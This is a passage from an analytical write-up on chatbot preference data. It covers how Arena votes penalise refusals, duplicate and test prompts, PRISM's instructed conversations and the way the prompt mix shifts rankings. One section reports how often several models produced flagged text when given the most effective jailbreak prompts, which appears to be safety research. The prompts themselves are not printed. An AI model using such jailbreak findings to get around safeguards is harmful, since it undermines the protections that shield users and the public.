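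The votes push a chatbot to refuse less both when a user asks for the joke and when a user asks for help planning a burglary, but a developer wants this only for the joke. A reward model receives the prompt and could in principle learn to treat the two requests differently, but it would need votes that favor refusing the burglary request, and Arena visitors seldom cast them. The voter is also the person who made the request, and has no particular reason to consider the homeowner's interests. This effect is inferred from how reward models work, since neither Pasch nor Kirk and colleagues trained one on their data to measure how much less a chatbot would refuse.

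The effect of refusals on a model's ranking is easier to estimate. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one gives ethical refusals to 10% of prompts and the other never does. Based on Pasch's regression, and counting a tie as half a win, the stricter model's win rate would fall by about 3.5 percentage points, putting it around 24 Elo points behind.

Li and colleagues describe an "Exclude Refusal" version of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which drops every battle in which at least one model refused. This removes most of the direct penalty for refusing, but it also removes the prompts on which models differ most in how they handle risk, so a model can't rank higher for refusing the right things.

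The site finds refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't assist". Pasch ran a similar search with a different list of phrases, then labelled both replies in a sample of the battles it found. Ethical refusals made up 17% of those replies, technical refusals 18% and disclaimers 25%. The rest were normal replies, many of them presumably from the model that hadn't triggered the search. So although this kind of search is quick, it can discard battles in which both models did the task, and it will miss refusals with unusual wording.

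The result also depends on who votes. A companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than Arena users did. A project that switches from human votes to AI judges could therefore reverse part of what its reward model learns about refusing, even if the mix of prompts stays the same.

### Anthropic's two sets of instructions

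Anthropic HH addresses the problem during collection by using different voting instructions for its two tasks. Workers asking for help picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those trying to provoke the model, a practice known as red teaming, picked the more harmful reply, which the developers then treated as the worse one.

A refusal therefore tends to lose in the helpful conversations, as it does on Chatbot Arena, but tends to count as the better reply in the adversarial ones, because a model that declines has usually said nothing harmful. The reward model is trained on examples of both and can learn from the prompt which standard applies.

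Reward models needed both kinds of conversation in their training data. Bai and colleagues report that a model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, while a model trained on a mixture could learn to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. A score worse than chance means the model had learned the wrong rule for those prompts, which is more serious than learning nothing.

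Adjusting the prompt mix would not make Arena votes on unsafe requests agree with Anthropic's, because the instructions change which reply wins on a given prompt.

The design also has drawbacks. In the adversarial half, an evasive reply beats a careful, useful one if it's even slightly less harmful, which can teach a chatbot to refuse too much. Workers who are paid to provoke a chatbot also won't necessarily write the same prompts as visitors who want explicit fiction or help with something illegal.

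### The case for keeping unsafe prompts

That last difference is a good reason to keep the unsafe prompts people send without being asked to. A public chatbot will receive them whether or not its developers trained or tested it on any. Zheng and colleagues left them in LMSYS-Chat-1M so that other researchers could study safety, and Kirk and colleagues left PRISM unmoderated for the same reason.

Zheng and colleagues took the top five jailbreak attempts for each of ten models and sent all 50 to several models. Llama-2-13B-chat produced flagged text for 16% of the prompts, Claude-2 for 18%, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for 34% each, a version of Vicuna-13B for 66% and Alpaca-13B for 74%. Every model got the same prompts, so users' choice of model can't explain these differences, as it might in the table of attempts. The prompts were unusually effective, so the percentages don't estimate how often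 the models fail in everyday use.

They also trained a small model to detect harmful messages, using about 1,000 flagged messages from each of the five categories, plus ordinary messages. Training raised its F1 score on the hard test from 0.35 to 0.65, compared with 0.36 for OpenAI's classifier.

Removing unsafe prompts can make other research questions impossible to answer. Kireyev had to use a restricted version of WildChat that keeps the flagged conversations, because they supplied most of the cases where a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. A curated set of safety prompts, like the one in RewardBench 2, is easier to publish and score, but it covers only the kinds of requests its creators chose.

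None of these uses depends on the visitors' votes. A project can keep an unsafe prompt as a record of what people ask, discard the visitor's vote, and have other people judge the replies under instructions that specify when a refusal is the better answer.

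## How often do users repeat the same test questions?

About a quarter of the prompts on Chatbot Arena closely resemble one that somebody sent on an earlier day. This figure comes from *How Many User Prompts are New?*, in which Dunlap, Lu and colleagues from the site's own team examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used a different sample and a stricter definition of a repeat, and found that about a fifth of the prompts in an average month were duplicates.

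Neither count includes a separate total for test questions, which people send to probe a model without needing the answer. Both counts also include greetings, prompts that one person sent several times, and possibly prompts sent by scripts.

### Why the same prompts come back

Dunlap and colleagues found that 2.1% of prompts were just a version of "hi" in some language, which comes to about 7,500 battles. A vote between two greetings is weak evidence of which model writes better code or gives better advice.

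Other visitors send the same prompt repeatedly. After voting, they start a new battle and paste it in for two more models. Some are testing the models, but a person who needs a cover letter may just want more drafts to choose from. Dunlap and colleagues welcome this habit because it spreads one prompt over many pairs of models and makes that person's votes more consistent. Repeating a prompt works a little like using a fixed question set, because differences between prompts can't explain why one model did better than another. But it also counts one person's question and taste several times.

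Test questions spread from person to person. Two well-known examples are how many r's are in "strawberry" and whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger. Most people can answer both at a glance, but many language models got them wrong, so the questions became a quick way to try out a new model. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the share of new prompts on Chatbot Arena fell sharply. Many of the most common prompts on those days were versions of the strawberry question.

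Scripts can also send prompts in bulk, as Zheng and colleagues suspected of the templated prompts in clusters 14 and 20 of LMSYS-Chat-1M. These two of the 20 clusters may hold more or less than 10% of the prompts, because k-means clusters vary in size and a batch of nearly identical texts easily forms its own cluster. A script that never votes doesn't affect the rankings, but it does change the record of what people ask.

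Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues ran a script of this kind to find out which unreleased models were on the site. It started 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. In each one, it asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted only for ties. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the scores.

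### The site's own count

Dunlap and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding and compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the embeddings of two prompts, a · b is their dot product, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The researchers read pairs of prompts to judge when two people were asking the same thing, and chose 0.7 as the threshold for a duplicate.

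They then looked for the closest match to each prompt among those from earlier days. About 75% of a day's prompts had no match at 0.7 or above. This share started at 100%, because the first prompts had nothing to match, and fell as earlier prompts accumulated. It levelled off between 70% and 80%, the rate Dunlap and colleagues expect in the long run. Eight months of data support that only loosely, since visitors' habits can change.

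Comparing each prompt with all earlier ones, including those from minutes before, should find more repeats. For this comparison, Dunlap and colleagues use 65% to mean two opposite things. They write that 65% of prompts had appeared before, but shortly afterwards they write that removing repeats by the same user on the same day raises the share of *unique* prompts from 65% to 80%.

The second meaning fits their other numbers better. They report that 60% of the repeats came from the user who sent the original prompt. If 35 of every 100 prompts are repeats, removing that 60% leaves 79 prompts, of which 65 (82%) are unique. This is close to the reported 80%. If 65 of every 100 were repeats, removing 60% of them would leave 61 prompts, of which 35 (57%) are unique. So about a third of prompts probably repeated an earlier one, and the same-day repeats came largely from people resending their own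 prompts.

The team also checked whether visitors were copying questions from popular benchmarks. Fewer than 1% of prompts matched one, so a model is unlikely to do well on Chatbot Arena just by memorising those benchmarks. But 1% of 355,575 prompts is still about 3,500, and the strawberry question shows that a question can become common on the site without coming from a benchmark.

### A count from one company's logs

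Singh and colleagues mostly work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, and they disclose this. They expected the site's published datasets to understate duplicates, because the operators had already removed many. They therefore counted duplicates in the requests that Cohere's servers received whenever one of its models took part in a battle.

The logs held 567,319 requests. After dropping empty records and conversations with more than one turn, Singh and colleagues had 197,217 left from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing exact copies and prompts with a similarity above 0.95 cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025, the highest month. They left February out of the monthly comparison because it had too little data.

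Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-duplicates are included.

| Source | Where it looks for a match | What counts as a match | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlap and colleagues | Any earlier day | Similarity of at least 0.7 | About 25% |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Any earlier moment | Similarity of at least 0.7 | Probably about 35% |
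| Singh and colleagues | The same month | Exact copy or similarity above 0.95 | 20.14% on average |
| Singh and colleagues | December prompts in January | Exact copy | 7.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | December prompts in January | Similarity above 0.95 | 9% |

### Why the counts differ

The two teams draw opposite conclusions from fairly similar figures. If 75% are new, then 25% are repeated, which is close to 20%. Some of this similarity is accidental, because the methods differ in ways that partly cancel out.

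A threshold of 0.7 is loose enough to match many differently worded versions of the strawberry question, and perhaps some questions that only share a subject. A threshold of 0.95 should mostly catch almost identical prompts. The two thresholds are hard to compare because the teams used different embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, which can give the same pair of prompts different similarity scores. Running both methods on one set of prompts would show how much the threshold matters.

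The measured repeat rate also depends on the time window. Dunlap and colleagues' main figure excludes same-day matches, which removes most of the effect of people resending a prompt. Singh and colleagues' monthly figure includes same-day matches. However, searching several months of old prompts will find matches that searching one month misses.

Cohere's logs also contain only part of the site's traffic. Suppose a visitor sends the same prompt in two battles, and each has a 10% chance of including a Cohere model. Cohere would receive at least one copy 19% of the time, but both copies only 1% of the time. Most repeats that reach the logs would therefore look like single prompts, and the true rate across the site could be higher than 20%.

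The duplicate count could also be too high. When both models in a battle are Cohere's, Cohere receives the same prompt twice although the visitor typed it once. Unless the researchers removed such pairs, they counted them as duplicates. This may have contributed to the peak in March, when Cohere was testing several unreleased models on the site.

Estimating how much independent evidence the votes contain requires counting every repeat, including those from the same day. The 7.3% and 9% figures are the relevant ones for judging whether developers can predict next month's prompts.

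### How repeats affect the scores

Repeats give a few prompts extra weight, especially in a new model's score, because people send test questions when a model comes out and it has few other votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can join the leaderboard. Suppose a new model has exactly 1,000, of which 50 are on the strawberry question, and it wins half of the other 950 battles. If it miscounts the letters and loses all 50, it wins 47.5% overall and ends up about 17 Elo points behind an average opponent. If it counts correctly and its opponents don't, it wins 52.5% and ends up about 17 points ahead, so this one question can change its score by about 35 points.

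If many people need help with the same thing, that request should count for more in the ranking. There is less reason to give test questions extra weight, because the people who ask them already know the answer and few will ever need a chatbot to count letters.

Repeats also make the scores look more certain than they are. Votes on copies of one prompt tend to go the same way, so each extra copy adds less information than a vote on a new prompt. Survey statisticians describe the effect with a simple formula. If m votes share a prompt and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average is larger than that of m independent votes by a factor of:

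1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 copies and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 5.8, so the 25 votes are as informative as about 4.3 independent votes. The effect on a whole leaderboard is smaller because most prompts are not repeated. If a tenth of the votes came in groups of 25 and the rest were on separate prompts, the average factor would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5.8 = 1.48, and the confidence intervals would need to be about 22% wider. The correlation of 0.2 is only an example. It would be lower for prompts on which people disagree, and higher for a question with one right answer that the same model keeps getting wrong.

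The operators' published methods don't clearly account for votes that share a prompt or a voter. Until July 2025 they computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the scores each time. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports a switch to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing. The entry doesn't mention any adjustment for shared prompts or voters.

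Finally, repeats help developers prepare. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends it, and LMArena also shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues argue that a large sample of one month's prompts gives a developer an advantage the next month, and they tested this by training models on Arena data. Memorisation can only help so much, because more than 90% of December's prompts did not come back in January, even in slightly different wording, but a developer could still learn which kinds of prompt to expect.

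In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena disputed several claims but did not address the duplication figures. It argued that any advantage from testing many versions of a model in private soon disappears as new votes come in. But new votes can still be on old prompts, so the concern about preparation remains.

### Removing duplicates barely changed Llama 3's results

The best evidence that repeats do little harm comes from LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?*, an analysis from May 2024. Meta's Llama 3 70B had quickly climbed to the top of the English leaderboard, and the operators wanted to know whether repeated prompts or a few busy voters had put it there. They took its battles against five leading models and searched for duplicates by fuzzy string matching, which compares spelling and so allows for small differences in typing. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates. (LMSYS prints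 the fraction 6658/7327 beside this figure, but that is 91%, the share left after removing them.)

| Opponent | Battles without ties | Llama 3's win rate | Win rate without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,328 | 51.28% | 51.58% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1,620 | 50.06% | 49.48% |
| GPT-4 0125 | 881 | 48.58% | 49.04% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 349 | 50.72% | 52.12% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1,437 | 47.74% | 47.73% |

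The largest change was 1.4 percentage points, against the opponent with the fewest battles. Chance alone would commonly move a win rate based on 349 battles by two or three points.

The counts also explain why so little changed. If duplicates make up a share d of the battles, removing them changes the overall win rate by:

d × (win rate on other prompts − win rate on duplicates)

De-duplication removed 634 (11%) of the 5,615 non-tied battles between Llama 3 and the five opponents. Llama 3 had won about 49% of the removed battles and just under 50% of the rest, so removing the duplicates could hardly affect its overall win rate.

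LMSYS ran a similar check on whether very active voters skewed its results. Half of all voters in the site's history had voted only once, but the most active had cast 591 votes. LMSYS calculated each model's win rate separately for each voter, then averaged those rates so that every voter counted equally. With ties counted as half a win, Llama 3's win rate went from 54.1% to 54.3%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 61.9% to 62.1%.

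These results show that ordinary repeats did not create Llama 3's high rank, but they are weaker evidence about test questions, because the battles took place before the burst of strawberry prompts in August 2024 and all six models were close in strength. A model that reliably fails a popular question, or one whose developers have prepared for it, could have a very different win rate on the duplicates. Matching by spelling would also have missed reworded questions. Repeating the analysis for a model released during a burst would be a better test.

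### How the site limits repeats

Less than two weeks after the Llama 3 analysis, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced a rule for removing duplicate prompts. The main concern was first-time visitors typing "hello". The rule takes the most common 0.1% of distinct prompts and keeps 25 copies of each. All other prompts already had about 25 copies or fewer, because 25 is the 99.9th percentile.

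The rule affected roughly 1,000 prompts, mostly greetings in different languages, and removed 8.6% of the votes. If those prompts were 0.1% of the total, the site had about a million distinct prompts and at least as many votes. The rule therefore removed at least 86,000 votes, and the average affected prompt must have occurred more than 110 times. The team also published vote records with the duplicates tagged, so outsiders can compute a ranking with or without them.

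In July 2025 LMArena strengthened the rule. The site now converts each prompt into a hash, a short code computed from the text, and counts how often each hash occurs. It treats the top 0.5% of prompts as high-frequency, keeps a limited number of copies of each and discards the extra copies. This removes about 10% of votes. A separate filter uses a language model to find prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, such as "What is your name?", and removes a little under 4% of votes. Some of these prompts would also be common repeats.

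Both versions of the rule miss many repeats. Under the 2024 version, a person who resends an unusual prompt ten times keeps all ten votes. Hashes normally match only identical texts, so a strawberry question with one extra word would count as a new prompt unless the site standardises the wording first. This helps explain why the rule removes about 10% of votes even though Dunlap and colleagues found a close match for about 25% of prompts.

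Under a stricter rule that kept only one copy of each prompt, a request that a thousand people needed would count no more than one that a single person typed as a joke. A cap reduces the weight of very common prompts without treating all prompts as equally common. However, it treats popular needs and popular test questions alike, because it depends only on how often a prompt appears.

Repetition may also have changed since these studies. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its chats with a single model into battles partway through, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that votes from these battles began to count in May. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Few of these battles are likely to begin with "hi", and a long conversation about someone's own project is less likely to match an earlier one than a question about the letters in a fruit's name.

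## How much does an instruction to participants change what they ask?

A one-sentence instruction can greatly change the topics people raise. In PRISM, the same people tended to ask about abortion and the war in Gaza when invited to discuss something controversial, about relationships and jobs when invited to discuss something important to them, and about recipes and travel when they could ask anything. Some models' rankings also changed with the instruction. Programming was not a major topic under any of the three instructions, so free choice alone can't explain the large share of coding prompts on Chatbot Arena.

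### Three instructions for the same people

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants were born in 75 countries, but nearly half joined through samples meant to match the census in the United Kingdom or the United States. All of them filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave, and 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

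Before each conversation, the participant picked one of three types. In an unguided conversation, they could ask or talk about anything. A values-guided conversation had to be about something that was important to them or represented their values, and the instruction suggested work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture. A controversy-guided conversation had to be about something controversial, or something people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. The researchers asked for two conversations of each type.

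Participants then wrote their own opening prompt. Up to four randomly chosen models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the site recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score continued the conversation.

Most people wrote prompts under all three instructions, so differences between the conversation types are unlikely to come from different groups of people writing them. A comparison between PRISM and another dataset is much harder to interpret, because the participants, the website and the models all differ.

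Participants didn't keep strictly to the quota. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over a conversation, kept 7,463 of the conversations after removing those with non-English prompts or possible personal information. Of these, 2,876 were unguided, 2,308 values-guided and 2,279 controversy-guided. The study removed 548 conversations, too few to bring either guided type up to the unguided total, so unguided conversations must have been the most common in the full dataset too.

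Kirk and colleagues attribute the unequal numbers of each conversation type to technical problems, misunderstood instructions and participants losing count, since the site displayed only the total number of conversations. People may also have found it easier to write a prompt when they could ask anything. For analyses that need equal numbers of each type, the researchers provide a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people.

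### From 8,011 opening prompts to 22 topics

Kirk and colleagues sorted only the opening prompts into topics, because later prompts depend partly on the model's earlier replies. They turned each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers, compressed it to 20, and used the HDBSCAN algorithm to look for dense groups of at least 80 prompts. GPT-4-turbo named each group, and the researchers checked the names.

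Unlike the k-means algorithm used on LMSYS-Chat-1M, HDBSCAN can leave prompts unclustered. It placed about 70% of the prompts in 22 clusters and left out the rest. This makes the clusters more coherent, but it hides any topic with fewer than 80 prompts. A few people seem to have pasted part of the instruction into the text box. One prompt reads "talk to the model about something important".

The researchers then fitted a regression for each topic:

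y = a + b₁V + b₂C + terms for gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion

Here y is 1 if a conversation opens on the topic and 0 if it doesn't. V is 1 for a values-guided conversation, C is 1 for a controversy-guided one, and both are 0 for an unguided one. If b₂ were 0.05 for abortion, people with the same recorded characteristics would be 5 percentage points more likely to open with abortion under the controversy instruction than in an unguided conversation. The calculation accounts for several conversations coming from the same person.

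### What each instruction brought out

| Instruction | Topics associated with it | A typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Popular culture, recipes, travel | A quick recipe for tonight's dinner |
| Something important to you | Relationships, job search, religion | What to do when you can't find work |
| Something controversial | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, Israel and Palestine, abortion | The arguments for and against abortion |

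Climate change was the only topic without a significant association with the type of conversation. It may fit all three instructions about equally well, because it can be a question of fact, a personal concern or a political dispute. A small sample probably doesn't explain the result, since the cluster held 193 prompts, more than the 158 about abortion, which did depend on the instruction.

Across the 22 regressions, Kirk and colleagues tested 682 coefficients and found 110 significant at the 99% level. Participants' gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion accounted for 638 of the coefficients, of which 73 were significant. The remaining 44, two per topic, were for the instructions, and 37 of those were significant. So 84% of the instruction coefficients were significant, compared with 11% of those for participants' characteristics.

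The two percentages don't measure the size of the effects. Each instruction covered thousands of conversations, but many demographic groups were small, so a real difference between them could easily go undetected. Personal characteristics did matter, since the 638 tests produced more significant results than the six or so expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people asked about gender more than men did, and people over 55 asked about elections and travel more than those under 25.

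The regressions explain little of the variation in topics, only 3% on average. This might suggest that the instructions hardly mattered, but the figure would be low even if they mattered a great deal. Suppose a topic makes up a share p of all prompts and occurs under only one of three equally common instructions. Its share is then 3p under that instruction and zero under the other two. The variance between instructions is (4p² + p² + p²) / 3 = 2p², and the total variance is p(1 − p), so the instruction explains:

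R² = 2p / (1 − p)

The average cluster holds about 3.2% of the prompts. For a topic of that size, an instruction that completely determined whether people could raise it would explain only 6.6% of the variation (R²), because most people given that instruction would choose something else. An average of 3% is substantial compared with that maximum, even though some of it comes from participants' characteristics.

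### The same instruction in different places

Participants who are told to discuss something controversial still choose the topic, and their choices can depend on where they live. Kirk and colleagues looked for small groups of nearly identical prompts and found several about local issues. People in the United States asked about gun laws, people in the United Kingdom asked about Brexit and Scottish independence, and people in Australia and New Zealand asked about treaties with indigenous peoples. Participants in almost every other region asked about abortion less often than those in the United States.

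The date of the study also affected what participants asked about. The study ran soon after the war in Gaza began and in the weeks before Christmas, and both became topic clusters. The same instructions a year later would probably have produced a different list of topics, so PRISM is better evidence of the kind of topic an instruction encourages than of how common any one topic will be.

Some participants independently asked the same thing. In fourteen prompts, participants asked whether God exists, in almost identical words. Half of these prompts came from religious participants and half from people with no religion. In another fourteen, participants asked what the model thought about abortion. The largest such group was 60 versions of "Hello", sent by paid participants.

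The researchers found 40 cases in which at least two participants happened to send the same prompt and received the same reply, so they could compare different people's ratings of it. Within these cases, the highest and lowest ratings differed by 35 points on average. When one person rated identical replies to the same prompt, the average difference was only about 6 points, so careless use of the slider explains little of the disagreement. However, many of the 40 cases were greetings, and participants hadn't been assigned to them at random.

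### Free choice without the programming questions

None of the 22 clusters is about programming. About 26% of Chatbot Arena prompts in 2025 were about coding. At that rate, PRISM's unguided conversations would have included roughly 740 coding prompts, which would very probably have formed a cluster, since the minimum size was 80. Some coding prompts may be among the 30% that were not clustered, but coding's share must have been far below the Arena's.

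Chatbot Arena may have so many coding prompts because it attracts so many programmers, whereas PRISM recruited its participants from Prolific's general pool of online workers. Kirk and colleagues compared the vocabulary of several datasets and found that many of the words unique to OpenAssistant concerned software or machine learning. OpenAssistant's volunteers probably resembled the Arena's visitors more than Prolific's workers.

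But the audience can't be the whole explanation. In PRISM's survey, 27% of the people who had used language models said they used them for technical or programming help and only 11% for travel advice, yet travel formed a cluster and programming didn't. Some people who used chatbots for code outside the study evidently asked about other things in it.

The task gave them several reasons to do so. They were being paid to hold six conversations and judge the replies, and many would have had no programming problem to solve at that moment. The models were instructed to keep replies within 50 words but often exceeded that. Replies averaged 89 words, and a separate technical limit cut them off at about 200. Few useful programs fit within that limit, and participants complained that some replies stopped abruptly. The prompts were short too, averaging 13 words, and their most common three-word phrase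 was "do you think".

Other parts of the study may also have influenced the unguided conversations. Participants had just written about their core beliefs in the survey, which may have encouraged them to raise serious topics. The quota could have had the opposite effect, because participants who knew that four of their six conversations had to be about values or controversies might have saved religion and politics for those and used the unguided ones for lighter topics such as dinner and films. This would make the differences between the three types larger than if separate groups had each received a single instruction.

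Participants also chose the order of the conversation types. If many started with the unguided type, those conversations would contain more greetings and early tests of what the models could do, while later conversations would reflect what people had learned, or their boredom. Assigning the order at random would remove this problem. Giving some people only the unguided instruction would also show how much the other two instructions affect what people ask in unguided conversations.

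### How rankings moved with the instruction

Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each type of conversation, using the balanced subset and only the first set of replies. They compared the ratings of every pair of replies to the same prompt, so four replies produced six comparisons. A difference of less than about 5 points counted as a tie.

They scored the models with Pairwise Rank Centrality, which works like a long series of challenges. The process starts with any model and picks a challenger at random. It switches to the challenger with a probability equal to the share of battles the challenger has won against the current model, and otherwise stays. After many repetitions, each model's score is the share of time the process has spent on it. Unlike the simplest form of Elo, this score doesn't depend on the order of the battles.

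Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones. Claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. The balanced subset has equal numbers of each type of conversation from every participant, so a preference for talking about politics among people who like Zephyr can't explain these shifts.

One possible reason is that Claude-2 was more reluctant to take sides. When a participant asked whether trans women should compete against other women in professional sport, Claude-2 replied that it had no definitive view, and the participant gave it 6 points out of 100. This is only one example, but PRISM participants also gave lower scores to refusals and to statements that an AI has no opinions. A model that answered every contested question cautiously would lose more points in controversy-guided conversations than in conversations about uncontroversial topics.

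The rule that the highest-rated model continues the conversation may also have affected the scores. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have rated a provocative or offensive reply highly because they wanted to keep arguing with that model. This would raise the scores of less cautious models most in the controversial conversations, whether or not people would want such a model for anything else.

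Chance probably accounts for some of the smaller movements. In the balanced subset, each model answered only about 400 opening prompts of each type. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 100 people, almost any of the ten best models could rank highly. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable under different scoring methods, but the middle was not. A model that climbs a place or two in the middle may therefore not be better suited to that kind of prompt.

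The participants' location changed the rankings about as visibly. For example, Mistral-7b rose seven places among people in Africa, and Llama-2-7b fell seven places among people in Asia. People in different regions also asked different things, so some of these shifts may reflect their prompts rather than their preferences.

### PRISM's ranking against Chatbot Arena's

Kirk and colleagues then compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena. For the 14 models that appeared in both, they drew 80 battles per pair from each dataset and applied the same scoring method. They repeated the draw 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on the Arena, while open models such as Zephyr-7b and Pythia-12b did better.

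The paper offers three possible explanations. PRISM's prompts are mostly about values and culture, while the Arena's are more often about tasks and code. PRISM's participants are also more diverse, and being paid gave them different incentives. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the datasets differ in all three ways.

The shifts in rankings between PRISM's own conversation types show that topic can affect rankings, but not how much of the gap with the Arena it explains. Comparing the Arena with only PRISM's unguided conversations would help. If the GPT models still did much worse in PRISM than in the Arena, the instructions to discuss values and controversies could not be the main reason. PRISM's lack of coding prompts could still be responsible, so the comparison would also need to exclude coding prompts from the Arena data.

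The limit on reply length is another possible cause. Longer replies scored higher in PRISM, by about 2.7 points for every 100 characters, after allowing for formatting, refusals and a few stock phrases. At that rate, 50 extra words (roughly 300 characters) would add around 8 points, so models that followed the instruction to be brief were at a disadvantage. If the GPT models followed instructions more closely than Zephyr did, this may have lowered their scores.

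The dates differ as well. Only 9,804 Arena battles took place in the month PRISM was collected. Kirk and colleagues considered this too few, so they included votes from other months. Arena visitors could have been asking different things in those months, and companies may have updated some of the models.

### Fixed and free prompts in later datasets

PRISM records the type of each conversation, so other researchers can choose their own mix. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) studies which values people prefer in chatbot replies. It used only the values-guided and controversy-guided conversations and sampled 200 people who had at least three of them. This focuses the data on the study's subject, but the findings may not apply to ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

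For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four replies (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Some conversations opened with a prompt from a list the researchers had prepared, and others with a prompt the annotator wrote. Annotators wrote all the later prompts themselves. Each conversation had two to four turns, so at least half of the prompts were the annotators' own, although a follow-up to a listed prompt will usually stay close to its subject.

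The annotators' own opening prompts bring the data closer to everyday use, while the listed prompts let researchers compare how different people judge the same replies. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same replies. PRISM had only 40 cases in which different people happened to rate the same reply to the same prompt.

This design could also have shown how people's own topics differ from the ones researchers choose for them, but the main text of the paper doesn't compare the two. Zhang and colleagues focus more on the replies. They argue that a prompt on which people disagree is of little use if all the models give much the same answer, because people can't vote for an answer that no model gave.

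They tested this on PRISM's opening prompts. In one version of the dataset, they kept the original replies from PRISM's 21 models. In another, Llama 3.3 70B wrote each reply independently. In a third, the same model wrote four replies at once after being told to represent diverse values. GPT-4o then picked the replies that best matched a particular outlook, such as traditional or secular, and the researchers trained models on its choices.

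When they fine-tuned models on either of the first two versions, the trained models expressed the chosen outlook more strongly than the untrained ones in only about half of comparisons, close to chance. With the third version, the trained models did so in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The prompts were the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the replies. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn a preference from these replies, not how well it would learn real people's preferences.

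Asking participants for controversial prompts may therefore not be enough to study disagreement, and it may not even be necessary. In a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15,000 people in the same five countries chose between replies to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. The researchers had prepared replies that reflected different values, and preferences varied widely within each country. The researchers had also picked the prompts, perhaps favouring ones where values could make a difference, so the result may not hold for everything people ask a chatbot. But someone who mentions a bereavement may want either religious comfort or secular advice, and a vote between those two replies reveals a difference in values even though nobody was told to raise a controversial subject.

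## How does the prompt mix change a leaderboard?

The prompt mix can decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher, but it rarely puts a weak model above a strong one. Chatbot Arena's rankings for different kinds of prompt mostly agree. But some models rank much higher on one kind than they do overall, so their place on the main leaderboard depends on how often visitors submit that kind of prompt.

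### An average over topics

Suppose model A beats model B in 40% of battles on coding prompts and 60% of battles on writing prompts. On a site where 60% of prompts are about coding and the rest are about writing, A wins 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 48% of all battles and ranks below B. On a site where only 20% are about coding, A wins 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 60% = 56% and ranks above B.

In general, a model's overall win rate W against an opponent is:

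W = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₖwₖ

Here k is the number of topics, p₁ is the share of prompts on the first topic, w₁ is the model's win rate on that topic, and so on. A win rate of W corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(W / (1 − W)) Elo points. A win rate of 48% puts A about 14 points behind B, and 56% puts it about 42 points ahead.

Every extra 10 percentage points of coding prompts lowers A's win rate by 2 points, or about 14 Elo points. The two models tie when coding makes up half of the prompts. The ranking can reverse only if each model is better on some type of prompt. If A won 55% of the coding battles instead of 40%, its overall win rate would be between 55% and 60% with any mix, so B could never overtake it.

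A leaderboard combines battles among many models, so its scores are not simple averages of win rates. For closely matched models, though, the overall score gap is close to the average of the gaps on each topic, weighted by each topic's share of prompts. A trails by 70 points on coding and leads by 70 on writing, so the weighted averages are again −14 and +42.

### Where Llama 3 won and lost

Removing duplicate prompts barely changed Llama 3 70B's results against five leading models in 2024, but its results differed widely by topic. LMSYS found that Llama 3 won more often on open-ended requests, such as brainstorming and writing, than on tasks with a narrower range of right answers, such as math and translation. Its highest win rate was on data processing, but that category had only 19 examples, so chance could easily have moved the figure by 10 percentage points or more.

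LMSYS also had GPT-4-Turbo count how many of seven difficulty criteria each prompt met. In 1,000 battles against the three top-ranked models, Llama 3's win rate fell from the high 50s to the low 40s as the count rose. If those figures were 58% and 42%, Llama 3 would lead by about 56 Elo points on the easiest prompts and trail by 56 on the hardest. Its overall win rate of nearly 50% therefore depended partly on how many hard prompts visitors sent. In a separate sample of 3,500 battles, about 27% of prompts counted as hard.

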